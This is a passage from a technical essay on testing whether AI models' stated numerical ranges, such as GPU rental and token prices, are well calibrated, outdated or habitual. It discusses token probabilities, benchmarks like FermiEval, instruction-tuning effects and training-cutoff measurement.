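Where a developer gives access to *token probabilities*, the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token, a tester can calculate the distribution of answers without drawing 50 of them. The probability of a number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model writes 2.74 as "2", "." and "74", then:

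P(2.74) = P("2") × P("." after "2") × P("74" after "2.") × P(stopping after "2.74")

Without the last factor, the calculation would count toward 2.74 some of the probability of longer numbers that begin with the same tokens, such as 2.745. Ansari (2026) used this method in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* on models asked for random whole numbers, adding the probabilities of each number's spellings with and without a leading space. In a check with 5,000 sampled answers from a small model, the most common number had a calculated probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the samples.

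The answer has to start with the number, or the token probabilities will partly reflect phrasing. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* with the Swedish lake Vänern. Only one word fits well after "Vänern is the largest lake in", but many fit after "Vänern is", even for a model that knows everything about the lake. Similarly, a model asked about rent could begin its answer with "about", "roughly" or "between" without being any less sure of the price.

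Reasoning causes a bigger problem. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the probability of a digit at the start of the reply is close to zero. In Ansari's tests, one Qwen3 model gave the token that opens the reasoning a probability of 99.97%. The tester could instead read the probabilities where the final number appears, but by then the reasoning has usually settled on a number and the model is mostly copying it. A probability of 99% for "$2.74" at that point shows little about whether another chain of reasoning would have led to $3.50.

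The full distribution is an average over all the chains that the model might have written:

P(answer) = average over chains of P(answer, given the chain)

Nobody can list every chain of thought a reasoning model might produce, so the tester has to go back to sampling complete answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives another reason for caution about token probabilities. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With the 8-billion-parameter model, higher-probability answers were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

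Many developers don't provide token probabilities. According to Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), OpenAI withholds them for most of its GPT-5 and o-series models, and provides them for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only when reasoning is switched off. A tester who uses the probabilities from those two models is therefore studying them in a mode that a buyer might never use.

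Even when token probabilities are available, they can be a poor measure of uncertainty. Kensho's researchers described a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and someone drawing one without looking. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour in such problems, by far more than the numbers justified. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), the underlying paper, also found that the order and choice of words affected the probabilities.

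### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues make the most direct comparison of stated ranges with token probabilities, using a benchmark called FermiEval. It contains 1,000 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, split into 500 for fitting corrections and 500 for testing. One question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is the exponent of a power of ten, so "13" means 10^13 pennies. Such quantities barely change from year to year, so outdated training data can't explain much of the models' errors.

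The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which the paper calls Grok-3-mini in one place and Grok-4-fast in another. The prompt allowed brief reasoning and asked for two whole numbers, L and U, to define a range from 10^L to 10^U. All the models' ranges were too narrow, and coverage stayed about the same as the nominal confidence level rose. At the 99% level, coverage averaged about 65%. Three open-weight models were also overprecise.

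GPT-4o-mini was the only one of the three main models whose provider disclosed enough token probabilities for the comparison. Epstein and colleagues asked it to give the exponent as a whole number and nothing else, then took the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They added exponents to a set, starting with the most probable, until the total probability passed the nominal level. The range ran from the lowest exponent in the set to the highest.

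| Nominal level | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of token-probability ranges | Score of stated ranges (lower is better) | Score of token-probability ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The token-probability ranges contained the truth far more often. At the 90% level, however, they had the worse interval score, probably because one unlikely exponent far from the others can stretch the whole range. (*Conformal correction*, which widens stated ranges using questions with known answers, scored better than both at every level.)

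The scores suggest that GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges hardly changed with the nominal confidence level. The penalty for a miss doubles between 90% and 95%, and the score doubled too, as it would if the ranges stayed nearly the same. Between 90% and 99%, the penalty rises tenfold and the score rose 8.5-fold.

The two methods differed in more than how they expressed uncertainty, because the model could reason briefly before stating a range but had to give the single number immediately. The paper also describes fitting a temperature for the token probabilities on the 500 training questions, but elsewhere says the method needs no training questions. Some of the gain in coverage may therefore come from fitting the temperature.

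Powers of ten are also a coarse scale for prices. Every hourly rent between about $0.32 and $3.16 rounds to the same exponent, so a model could do well on FermiEval without knowing whether an H100 rents for $1 or $3 an hour.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose a theory, the *perception tunnel*, to explain why coverage stays at around 65%. In this theory, a model has a full probability distribution for a quantity but uses only a random slice of it for each answer. The slice contains a share β of the total probability. The model calculates its range as if the slice were the whole distribution.

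Suppose β is 0.65 and the slice happens to run from the 20th to the 85th percentile. A 90% range leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, so its bounds are at these percentiles of the full distribution:

lower bound: 20 + 0.05 × 65 = 23.25

upper bound: 20 + 0.95 × 65 = 81.75

The range contains 58.5% of the full distribution. In general, let the slice start at a random point I and let α be the probability that the range is supposed to leave out. Writing F for the full distribution, as before:

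F(lower bound) = I + β × α ÷ 2

F(upper bound) = I + β × (1 − α ÷ 2)

coverage = F(upper bound) − F(lower bound) = β × (1 − α)

The starting point cancels out. Coverage can therefore never exceed β, however high the nominal level. With β at 0.65, the formula gives these figures for GPT-4o-mini:

| Nominal level | Coverage predicted with β = 0.65 | Coverage observed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
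| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

With 500 questions, the standard error of each observed figure is about 2 points, so the predictions are fairly close, but they are weak support for the theory. The value of β comes from the same results it is supposed to explain, and a constant coverage of 62% fits the three figures slightly better. A model whose ranges did not depend on the nominal level would produce that constant. The whole-number bounds could also keep coverage flat, because the smallest possible widening is a factor of ten.

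The formula also assumes that the full distribution is calibrated. If GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities reflect that distribution accurately, it isn't calibrated, because the 99% intervals based on them contained the true value only 90% of the time. The limit of 20 tokens could account for part of that shortfall.

Coverage also can't show whether the slice moves. A model that always used the middle 65% of its distribution would have exactly the same coverage as one that used a random 65%. The difference matters because random slices would make the missing width recoverable. If the slice's starting point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − β, then F(lower bound) is spread evenly over a stretch of length 1 − β that starts at β × α ÷ 2. The α ÷ 2 point of many repeated lower bounds is then at:

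β × α ÷ 2 + (1 − β) × α ÷ 2 = α ÷ 2

This is the correct lower bound of the full range, and it does not depend on β. The same holds for the upper bound. A tester could therefore ask for a 90% range 50 times, take the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds, and recover the full range without knowing how large the slices were.

For example, a model's full 90% range for an H100's rent might be $2.00 to $3.92, assuming a bell curve on the log scale. With β at 0.65, its stated lower bound would vary between $1.92 and $2.63 from one conversation to the next, and its upper bound between $2.98 and $4.08. The 5% point of the lower bounds would be $2.00 and the 95% point of the upper bounds $3.92. If a real model's bounds barely change over 50 repeats, it isn't using random slices, and this method will only reproduce the narrow range.

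Epstein and colleagues prove that the method works if the theory is true, but they report no experiment with repeated bounds. They also describe a version of the 50-answer procedure, with a temperature chosen to bring coverage close to the nominal level, but say they didn't run it because it requires so much sampling. When β is close to zero, each slice is almost a single value, so asking for the range repeatedly amounts to asking repeatedly for single numbers.

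### Small samples in human memory

In *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed a similar explanation for people's narrow ranges, the *naive sampling model*. In this model, people accurately describe the few relevant cases they have in mind, but assume the whole population has the same properties as that small sample. For example, someone estimating an unfamiliar chip's rent might recall five rents for similar chips and give their spread as the range.

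A small sample makes such a range too narrow even if the sample is fair. Suppose the five recalled rents and the true one are six independent draws from the same distribution. The true rent is equally likely to be in any position when the six are sorted, so it has a two in six chance of being the lowest or the highest. A range from the lowest to the highest recalled rent therefore contains the true rent 67% of the time. To give a 99% range, the person would have to go beyond the rents they recalled.

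With four recalled values, the figure is 60%, and with five it is 67%. GPT-4o-mini's coverage of 59% to 64% is within or close to that range, so the theory that the model recalls four or five values fits the FermiEval results about as well as the perception tunnel theory does. No evidence from inside the model favours either theory.

The human model also predicts that overconfidence depends on the form of the question. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) notes that people can be fairly realistic when they judge probabilities but are extremely overconfident when they produce ranges. Small samples can explain the gap. If three of five recalled rents are between $2 and $4, a person who judges that range will give it a 60% chance. Such proportions are right on average, but the distance between a small sample's extremes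 is systematically too short. A tester could try both forms on an AI model by asking for a 90% range in one conversation and, in another, for the probability that the same range contains the true value.

Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) ran four experiments on how people estimate single values. The results fitted a model in which people draw a small sample when asked, limited by short-term memory, better than one in which they store a summary of the whole distribution. Some participants guessed values that they had shown they knew were the least likely.

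### Reading the spread from a model's activations

Asking a model the same question 50 times takes 50 times as much computation as asking once. Piskorz and colleagues' small predictor would avoid most of that computation by estimating the spread of a model's numerical answers from the model's internal activations. Its central estimates were about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers.

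Its ranges are well calibrated only in a limited sense. Piskorz and colleagues counted how many of the *model's own samples* fell inside the predicted range, and did not count how often the true next value did. On artificial series, the 90% ranges contained about 91% of the samples. Results on real series depended on the predictor's training data:

| Data used to train the predictor | Share of the model's samples inside its 90% range |
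|---|---|
| Other series from the same real datasets | 88.5% |
| Real datasets other than the one tested | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

If the model gave $2.50 every time and the price was $3.50, a perfect predictor of the model's answers would give a very narrow range around $2.50. The researchers compared central estimates with true values and found that the predictor's errors were about the same size as the model's, but that comparison doesn't involve the width of the range.

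*Zero-shot Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Large Language Models* (2024) had Llama 3 8B predict the next value in a series, built ranges from the token probabilities, and checked them against the true values. The ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. A model's token probabilities can therefore be a good guide to real uncertainty when the data is in the prompt. Neither result shows that the same is true of prices recalled from training, and both methods need access to the model's internal workings or token probabilities.

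### Narrowing after instruction tuning

The comparison so far has treated the spread of repeated answers as the model's real uncertainty. *Instruction tuning*, post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, makes this doubtful. Ansari compared 15 *base models*, which have had only the main stage of training, with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model had to pick a random whole number from 1 to some limit, so ideally every number would be equally likely. All 15 tuned versions were further from equal probabilities than their base versions.

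Ansari measured the share of probability that was on the wrong numbers. In one extreme case, with a limit of 30, tuning raised this share from 13.5% to 96.6% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, which then put practically all its probability on 17. The narrowing was in the model's own probabilities, so the sampling software didn't cause it.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, followed one model, OLMo 2, through its training. The distance between its sampled answers and the requested distribution grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 at the end. Raising the temperature can't always correct this. For some requests, GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than a million times as probable as the next one. Getting a 70/30 split between the two answers would require a temperature of about 17,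 but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

This matters for ranges because the same models could often describe the distribution well. When asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 conversations. When asked to state the probabilities, it gave 70% and 30%. It may have just been repeating the prompt, but Jang and colleagues found a similar gap when the prompt didn't contain the answer. When GPT-4o was asked to reproduce Americans' replies to 100 survey questions, one direct description was about half as far from the real results (0.22) as a set of simulated individual replies (0.46).

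If a model answers "$2.50" in 49 of 50 conversations but also gives a range of "$2 to $4", the mismatch suggests that the stated range could be a habit of style. The stated range could also reflect what the model has learned better than the repeated answers do, since tuning may have made those answers nearly identical. Distinguishing these explanations requires true values, to check whether the stated ranges or the ranges of repeated answers get better interval scores over many questions.

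Tuning can also weaken the link between agreement and accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. Across more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were well calibrated, meaning that when 70% of the answers agreed, the common answer was right about 70% of the time. Many tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, training on example answers did little harm to calibration, but further training on preferences between pairs of answers made it much worse.

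Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by what each training stage rewards. The main stage uses a proper score, so a model that gave its common answers too much probability would lose points, and training would correct it. Preference training lacks this correction. Their explanation also requires the model to have a good estimate of its likely answer before it starts writing, which is rarely possible when the answer depends on a long calculation. Base models that reasoned step by step were indeed poorly calibrated on mathematics, although they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the 50 answers.

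Tuning doesn't always make the spread worse. In three pairs of small models, Abaskohi and colleagues found that the tuned version passed their test of randomness 1 to 9 percentage points more often than the base version. Base models' answers vary more but are sometimes impossible values. If a developer has released both versions, a tester can run the 50-answer procedure on each. If the base model's answers range from $1.50 to $4 and the tuned model's are all $2.50, tuning probably removed some of the spread.

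### Errors that every answer shares

Repeated answers can reveal only errors that vary from one answer to the next. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied *self-consistent errors*, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its default reply. According to Althoubi's summary, a standard measure of disagreement separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. For self-consistent errors, the score was 0.46. These errors didn't become rarer in larger models.

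Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi measured how often two independent wrong answers to the same problem were identical. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, switching on reasoning raised this rate from 38% to 51% for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one, and the rate rose in all ten comparisons. The models also made far fewer mistakes with reasoning, so the overall benefit of taking the most common answer stayed about the same. But when a model is still wrong, its repeated answers are too similar to give a wide enough range.

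When asked about AI figures, a model can make the same mistake in every answer for many reasons. If most public estimates of a training run's compute rest on one wrong assumption, all 50 answers may repeat it. Rewording the question won't help, because the model still draws on the same sources. The answers also share any error caused by outdated information, because they all come from training data with the same cutoff.

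Asking the model the same question more times doesn't reduce an error that all its answers share. Suppose each answer is the true value plus that shared error and a random error of its own. Going from 50 answers to 5,000 makes the average of the random errors ten times smaller but leaves the shared error unchanged.

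## Testing whether a range is out of date

Changing the date in a question can reveal that a model's information is old, provided the tester knows how much a good range should change in response. Repeating the same question can't reveal this.

### How far a range should move and widen

Suppose a model learned a price at its training cutoff, and someone asks for the price t years later. On a log scale:

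ln(price now) = ln(price at the cutoff) + g × t + random movement

Here g is the *trend*, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the price. The model is uncertain about all three terms. Write s₀ for the standard deviation of its uncertainty about the log price at the cutoff, s for its uncertainty about the trend, and σ for the *volatility*, the standard deviation of one year's random movement. If the three are independent, their variances add:

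variance = s₀² + s² × t² + σ² × t

Uncertainty about the trend grows fastest because a wrong trend pushes the estimate in the same direction every month. Doubling the time doubles this error and quadruples its variance. Random movements partly cancel out, so doubling the time only doubles their variance. A range that reflects the model's uncertainty must therefore shift with the expected trend and widen over time.

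Take an invented price of $10 per million tokens at the cutoff that then falls about tenfold a year. Nine months later, the price is:

$10 × 10^(−0.75) = $1.78

A range of "$5 to $15" was fine at the cutoff but now misses by a factor of 2.8. Its log interval score has risen from 1.1 to 21.8. Lowering both bounds by the same factor as the price gives $0.89 to $2.67, which contains the true value, but only by treating the rate of decline as known. Suppose that, as far as anyone could tell at the cutoff, the yearly fall could be anything from threefold to thirtyfold:

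upper bound: $10 ÷ 3^0.75 = $4.39

lower bound: $10 ÷ 30^0.75 = $0.78

The range should then be about $0.78 to $4.39, a width ratio of 5.6. Even this assumes an exact starting price and no random movement. To include both, treat "threefold to thirtyfold" as a 90% range, which makes s about 0.70. Let the starting price have a 90% range with a width ratio of 3 (s₀ = 0.33), and let σ be 0.30:

| Time since the cutoff | Variance from starting price | Variance from trend | Variance from random movement | 90% range | Width ratio |
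|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | $5.77 to $17.32 | 3.0 |
| 3 months | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 | $2.92 to $11.11 | 3.8 |
| 9 months | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.07 | $0.61 to $5.61 | 9.2 |
| 18 months | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.14 | $0.05 to $2.31 | 46 |

After nine months, uncertainty about the starting price makes up only a quarter of the variance. A well-calibrated range is too wide to use for budgeting after 18 months.

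A range for H100 rental prices, by contrast, should widen without moving much, because it is hard to predict which way they will go. Their rise after late 2025, for example, was unexpected.

The model may also be unsure how much time has passed. In the invented case, if its error in elapsed time had a standard deviation of three months, this would add about 0.32 to the variance, more than the trend adds at nine months. The tester is also unsure of t, because it depends on when the model's knowledge ends.

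### Where a model's knowledge ends

A developer's published cutoff describes a model's training data, but the model may not have retained the numbers in it. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions, each with three or four options, about 2,226 dated US facts covering monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions. A model could often have found the right option by repeating the previous month's figure, so the researchers counted numerical answers as knowledge only where that shortcut failed.

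By this measure, GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. If a price falls tenfold a year, dating the model's knowledge ten quarters too late changes the expected price by a factor of about 300.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, tested newer models with 200 questions for each month, on economic news and market movements in China and the US. To each model's monthly accuracy they fitted a high level, a straight decline and a low level. These are the first months at the low level, with the central 90% of the dates they got by resampling the questions:

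| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | First month at the low level | Resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

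The two dates agree for Claude Haiku 5.5, but its accuracy had been declining since October 2025, eight months before its cutoff. The model therefore has little information about those months, and a price it gives for June 2026 may be an older one. If prices fall tenfold a year, they fall by a factor of 4.6 in eight months.

Other methods also give cutoffs that differ from the published dates. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) asked models which way the market had moved, given only the date, and found that their recall ended as much as eight months before the stated cutoff. Asking a model for its own cutoff is less reliable. In *LLMLagBench*, Grok 3 gave October 2023, although its developer stated November 2024 and the test measured December 2024.

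Verb tense gives a rougher estimate of when a model's training data ends. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year in which 13 base models switched from "was" to "is" or "will" differed from the end of their training data by about ten months on average. This dates the data to within a year or so, but a price that falls tenfold a year falls by a factor of about seven in ten months.

A tester is better off asking the model for past values of the quantity, month by month, and noting when the answers stop being accurate. That is the date to use for t, even if the model has news from later months.

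### Asking for the price on several dates

The tester can now ask for a 90% range for the price at the measured cutoff and, in a separate conversation, for the price today. Here are four invented models answering about the $10 price, which is $1.78 today:

| Model | Range at the cutoff | Range nine months later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | $6 to $17 | $0.60 to $5.60 | Allows for the trend and for uncertainty about it |
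| L | $5 to $15 | $5 to $15 | Gives the old price as the current one |
| M | $5 to $15 | $0.90 to $2.70 | Allows for the trend but treats it as certain, or always uses a width ratio of 3 |
| N | $5 to $15 | $2 to $40 | Allows for change but not for the direction of the trend |

Models K and M both gave ranges that contain today's price. If the price had fallen fourfold a year instead of tenfold, it would now be $3.54, which is outside M's range. Comparing M's two ranges reveals this weakness even though its answer for today was right.

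More dates make the test stronger. The tester can ask about the cutoff and about 3, 9 and 18 months later, and convert each 90% range into the variance it implies:

implied variance = (ln(upper bound ÷ lower bound) ÷ 3.29)²

A width ratio of 3 implies a variance of 0.11, and a ratio of 9.2 implies 0.45. If a model's ranges accurately reflect its uncertainty, the implied variances start above zero and curve upward when plotted against time. If the line is flat, the widths don't account for elapsed time. This test doesn't require true values, so it can include future dates.

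Models are inconsistent about dates. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) took 2,003 facts that were true for a limited period, such as a marriage or a term of office, and varied the date in the question. They checked whether 18 models gave the right answer a higher probability when the date was correct than when it was not. The five best models did so in 72% to 83% of comparisons, but no model passed every comparison for more than 6% of the facts. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but it still makes sense to average over many quantities and write every date in the same format.

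Poor results on later dates could also mean that those dates were harder to get right. Comparing models with different cutoffs can rule this out. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), GPT-5.1's forecasting errors jumped for questions after its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's jumped for questions after its cutoff in January 2025. Human forecasters did about equally well on the earlier and later questions, with average Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243 (a squared error, so lower is better). Someone testing price ranges can check whether ranges from the model with the earlier cutoff start to miss at earlier dates.

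### Stating today's date

A question about "the current price" makes the model infer the date. A tester can remove any date from the system prompt, then ask the question with and without today's date. If the range given without the date matches prices at the model's training cutoff and the range given with it has shifted, the model was assuming too early a date, and stating the date fixes at least part of the problem. If both ranges match prices at the cutoff, the model needs newer information.

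The current-year study gives a reason to expect the second result, because a date in the prompt rarely changed a model's verb tense. But the results varied across the 12 models and versions tested. The year a model reported matched the stated year in 23% to 100% of cases, and the year implied by its verb tense matched in 0.3% to 53%. The figures of 94.6% and 1.7% for these two measures come from one small model, OLMo2-1B, which van Adrichem and colleagues had fine-tuned with the year in its instructions.

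The test also used more extreme years than a buyer would, ranging from 1900 to 2250. In one set of results, telling the small model that the year was 2029 shifted its verb tenses to fit 2029, but telling it 2041 shifted them only far enough to fit 2024. A realistic change of a year or two may therefore work better than the 1.7% suggests.

Qian and colleagues tried the opposite, telling models to answer as if on a past date. GPT-5's claims to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. When told that it was 31 December 2020, for example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then "predicted" $55.51, the actual price. Stating an earlier date doesn't remove a model's later knowledge, so the range "at the cutoff" should be for a date when the model's knowledge actually ended.

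Jia found a larger effect on the content of answers. The study gave models monthly snapshots of economic data and asked for trading ideas, with and without the date. In all six 2026-generation models, adding the date made the ideas more pessimistic for crisis months than for calm ones, although the data was the same. None of the three 2024 models with measurable results showed this. When the data carried a false date, the pessimism tended to follow that date. A stated date can therefore affect newer models' answers, at least for periods covered by their training data. For a date after the training cutoff, the model would have to extrapolate.

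### Supplying one recent figure

Next, the tester adds one dated price to the question, such as "$2.15 per million tokens one month ago" in the invented case. The starting price is now certain and t is only a month, so the 90% range for today should be about $1.50 to $2.12, a width ratio of 1.4.

If the model's range moves close to that, the original error came mostly from old information. If the range moves but keeps a width ratio of 3, the width probably comes from habit. A model could also copy any number it sees, so the tester should also give it the same figure with a date long before the cutoff. A model that takes the date into account would hardly change its range.

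An earnings test by Li and colleagues suggests how much recent figures can help. They asked models to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share and accepted answers within 5 cents or 10%, whichever was larger. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% for results published after it had fallen to a low level. In a separate task, they gave models the latest four quarters of results and the company's guidance, and asked for a forecast. The forecasts were worse for the later period, but so were an older control model's, and the difference between the two models was small enough to be chance. This fits the explanation that the supplied figures made up for the missing knowledge, but doesn't prove it, because forecasting is a different task from recall.

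### Counting misses that trail the market

Counting misses above and below the range works for a single market. In a test that mixes falling token prices with rising rents, old ranges would be too high for the token prices and too low for the rents, so the misses would cancel out. A better method counts a miss as *trailing* if the price has moved beyond the range since the cutoff, and as *leading* if the range assumed too large a change.

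Trailing misses are a fault only if the change was predictable. If nobody could have known which way a rent would go, even a perfectly calibrated model would centre its range on the last known rent. The rent would then have to move a long way to leave the range, so nearly every miss would be trailing. The tester should instead check how often the ranges miss, because 90% ranges that miss 10% of the time are wide enough.

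When a quantity follows a predictable trend, a well-calibrated range shifts with it, and its misses should split about evenly between trailing the actual value and leading it. Suppose a model's ranges for token prices miss 20 times, and 17 of the misses are trailing. If the misses were independent, chance would produce at least 17 trailing misses only about 0.1% of the time, so the ranges almost certainly moved too little. But one unexpected price cut can cause many trailing misses at once, so the test should cover several markets and cutoffs.

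### Outdated numbers in Norwegian law

A range that misses today's value needn't be an old one. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, tested this for single numbers, using amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law. Each of the 916 questions asked for the value on a stated date. The benchmark includes each rule's history, so it can sort answers into correct ones, outdated ones that match an earlier value, and wrong ones that match neither. Here are results for three models on the 880 questions in the main analysis:

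| Model | Correct | Outdated | Wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 11.2% | 44.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.7% | 5.5% | 81.6% | 1.2% |

Outdated answers were a small share of the errors. Of Opus 5.5's 408 wrong answers, 359 matched no value in the rule's recorded history, although some may match values from before the records begin. Its outdated answers were typically a year old. Because a model's range may never have been right, a tester should check whether it fit the price at the cutoff before concluding that a miss was due to outdated information.

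Nicolaysen also tested, using an analysis plan published in advance, whether outdated answers were more common for values that took effect after a model's cutoff. Across five models, the share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher after the cutoff, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 28.9. This difference may partly reflect chance matches rather than staleness, because rules that had changed after the cutoff also had more earlier values, about 8 to 10 on average against 6. A random guess was therefore more likely to match one of them and count as outdated.

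A stricter analysis counted only one outdated answer per question, the most recent value that differed from the correct one. The difference fell to 3.9 points, with an interval of −3.6 to 12.7. Nicolaysen concludes that the support for the effect isn't robust, even though the effect held up in all the other planned checks.

I think the stricter count may be too strict. If a model's knowledge ends well before its stated cutoff, it may give a value from two or three years ago, and this analysis would not count that as outdated. The interval also includes both no effect and a fairly large one. The test included only 115 readable answers about values from after a cutoff, so it leaves the question open.

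It is especially easy to mistake a current price range for an out-of-date one. The rental price of an H100 has taken many values in the past two years, so almost any plausible range will fit some earlier month if a tester searches the whole history for the best match. The tester can avoid this by choosing one comparison date in advance, the model's measured training cutoff, and checking whether the range fits the price on that date better than today's price.

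In a follow-up, *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, Nicolaysen (2026) tested whether further training changes how often a model gives old values. The study compared Google's Gemma 4 with Borealis 2, a version that the National Library of Norway trained further, on 411 questions to which both gave readable answers. On 10 questions only Borealis 2's answer was outdated, and on 11 only Gemma 4's was, a difference of −0.2 percentage points (interval −2.7 to 2.5). Of each model's readable answers, 5.6% were outdated.

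This rules out a large difference between these two models but shows little about staleness in general. All the values had taken effect before both models' cutoffs. Borealis 2 got only 14 of 503 right and Gemma 4 only 23, so both models had learned too few of the values to have many old ones to repeat.

### Detecting changed facts from a model's activations

The best results in detecting staleness come from using a model's internal activations. Elbadry and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple formula that turns these activations into a score, to detect it. Its data covered 1,342 facts with records of when they changed, such as who coached a team.

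The earlier figures of 0.80 to 0.93 for the probe and about 0.5 for measures of uncertainty, correctness and consistency are *AUROC* values on facts the probe had not seen in training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fact that has changed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fact that hasn't.

The probe could have scored well just by using the year in the question, since facts are more likely to have changed by 2026 than by 2015. The researchers prevented most of this by using only questions about years after each model's cutoff. When they included all years, the scores rose to between 0.94 and 0.98.

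Another shortcut is to learn which kinds of fact change often. To check for this, the researchers scored each fact by its past rate of change:

chance of change = 1 − exp(−yearly rate × years since the cutoff)

A team that replaces its coach every two years on average has a 63% chance of having a new one after two years. Predicting changes from the average rate in this way uses nothing from inside the model, and it scored 0.709, well above every uncertainty measure. The probe scored 0.905 on the same questions, so it picked up more than the rate of change.

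The uncertainty measures failed because the models were often confident when they named someone who had already left. A threshold on the uncertainty of the answer's tokens missed 55% of these answers, and 31% of them had lower uncertainty than the median correct answer. If price ranges behave the same way, a narrow range won't indicate that the price is current.

The probe can't yet be used to tell whether a price range is out of date, because the six models tested had at most 9 billion parameters and none of the facts were numbers. A coach has either changed or not, but a GPU rent has nearly always changed, and the buyer needs to know by how much. For now, the simple rule is easier to apply to prices. Instead of asking how often a fact has changed, the buyer can ask how far the price usually moves in a year, which anyone with a price history can answer without access to the model.

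### Whether ranges widen with time since the cutoff

The drift model predicts how the width of a well-calibrated range would change with the time since an AI model's training cutoff. No published study seems to have measured how the width of models' stated ranges changes over that time.

Qin and Andriushchenko came closest to this test. Their questions had answers dated across a five-month period, and their models had different cutoffs, but they plotted width against error rather than elapsed time. Sorting their ranges by time since the cutoff could give a rough first estimate. Each month had different questions, however, so a month with harder questions could be mistaken for an effect of time.

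Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Models express more doubt about events after their cutoff when the question gives the date. In tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 answered that it didn't know 46% of the facts from before its measured cutoff and 100% of those from after it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share rose from 22% to 78%. Such models might also widen their ranges for dates after the cutoff. But GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of share prices while picking the right one 59% of the time, so its expressed doubt about prices was already excessive before the cutoff. A range that is already too wide for that reason might not widen much more after the cutoff.

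In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), models continued series of numbers from physics simulations, with each prediction becoming part of the input for the next. As they predicted further ahead, their errors grew, but their uncertainty, measured by the spread of their token probabilities, shrank. The models may have treated their earlier guesses as data. The same could happen when a model works from an old price to a current one month by month and treats each estimate as a known value.

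A direct study would be simple to run. A tester could ask four models with different cutoffs for a 90% range for each of 50 quantities on each of five dates, and repeat every question ten times, which makes 10,000 short answers. If the implied variances rise with the time since each model's own cutoff, and rise faster for quantities with more volatile histories, then the widths reflect some allowance for change. Including slow-moving quantities, such as a city's population, would help to detect models that widen every range when given a late date.

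## Testing whether a range is a habit of style

A model that answers "$2 to $4" for every date may be repeating old prices, or it may give that kind of range for any price. If the price was near $3 at the training cutoff, changing the date won't separate these explanations, but changing details in the question that don't affect the price can.

### Habits that could set the width

Five habits could produce a range without any estimate of how wrong the model might be:

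| Habit | Typical sign | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Round endpoints | Bounds such as $2, $2.50 or $5 | Ask in a different unit |
| A fixed percentage either side | The same width ratio for many quantities, such as 1.5 for plus or minus 20% | Plot the width ratios of a hundred ranges |
| Doubling from low to high | A width ratio of 2 | Plot the width ratios |
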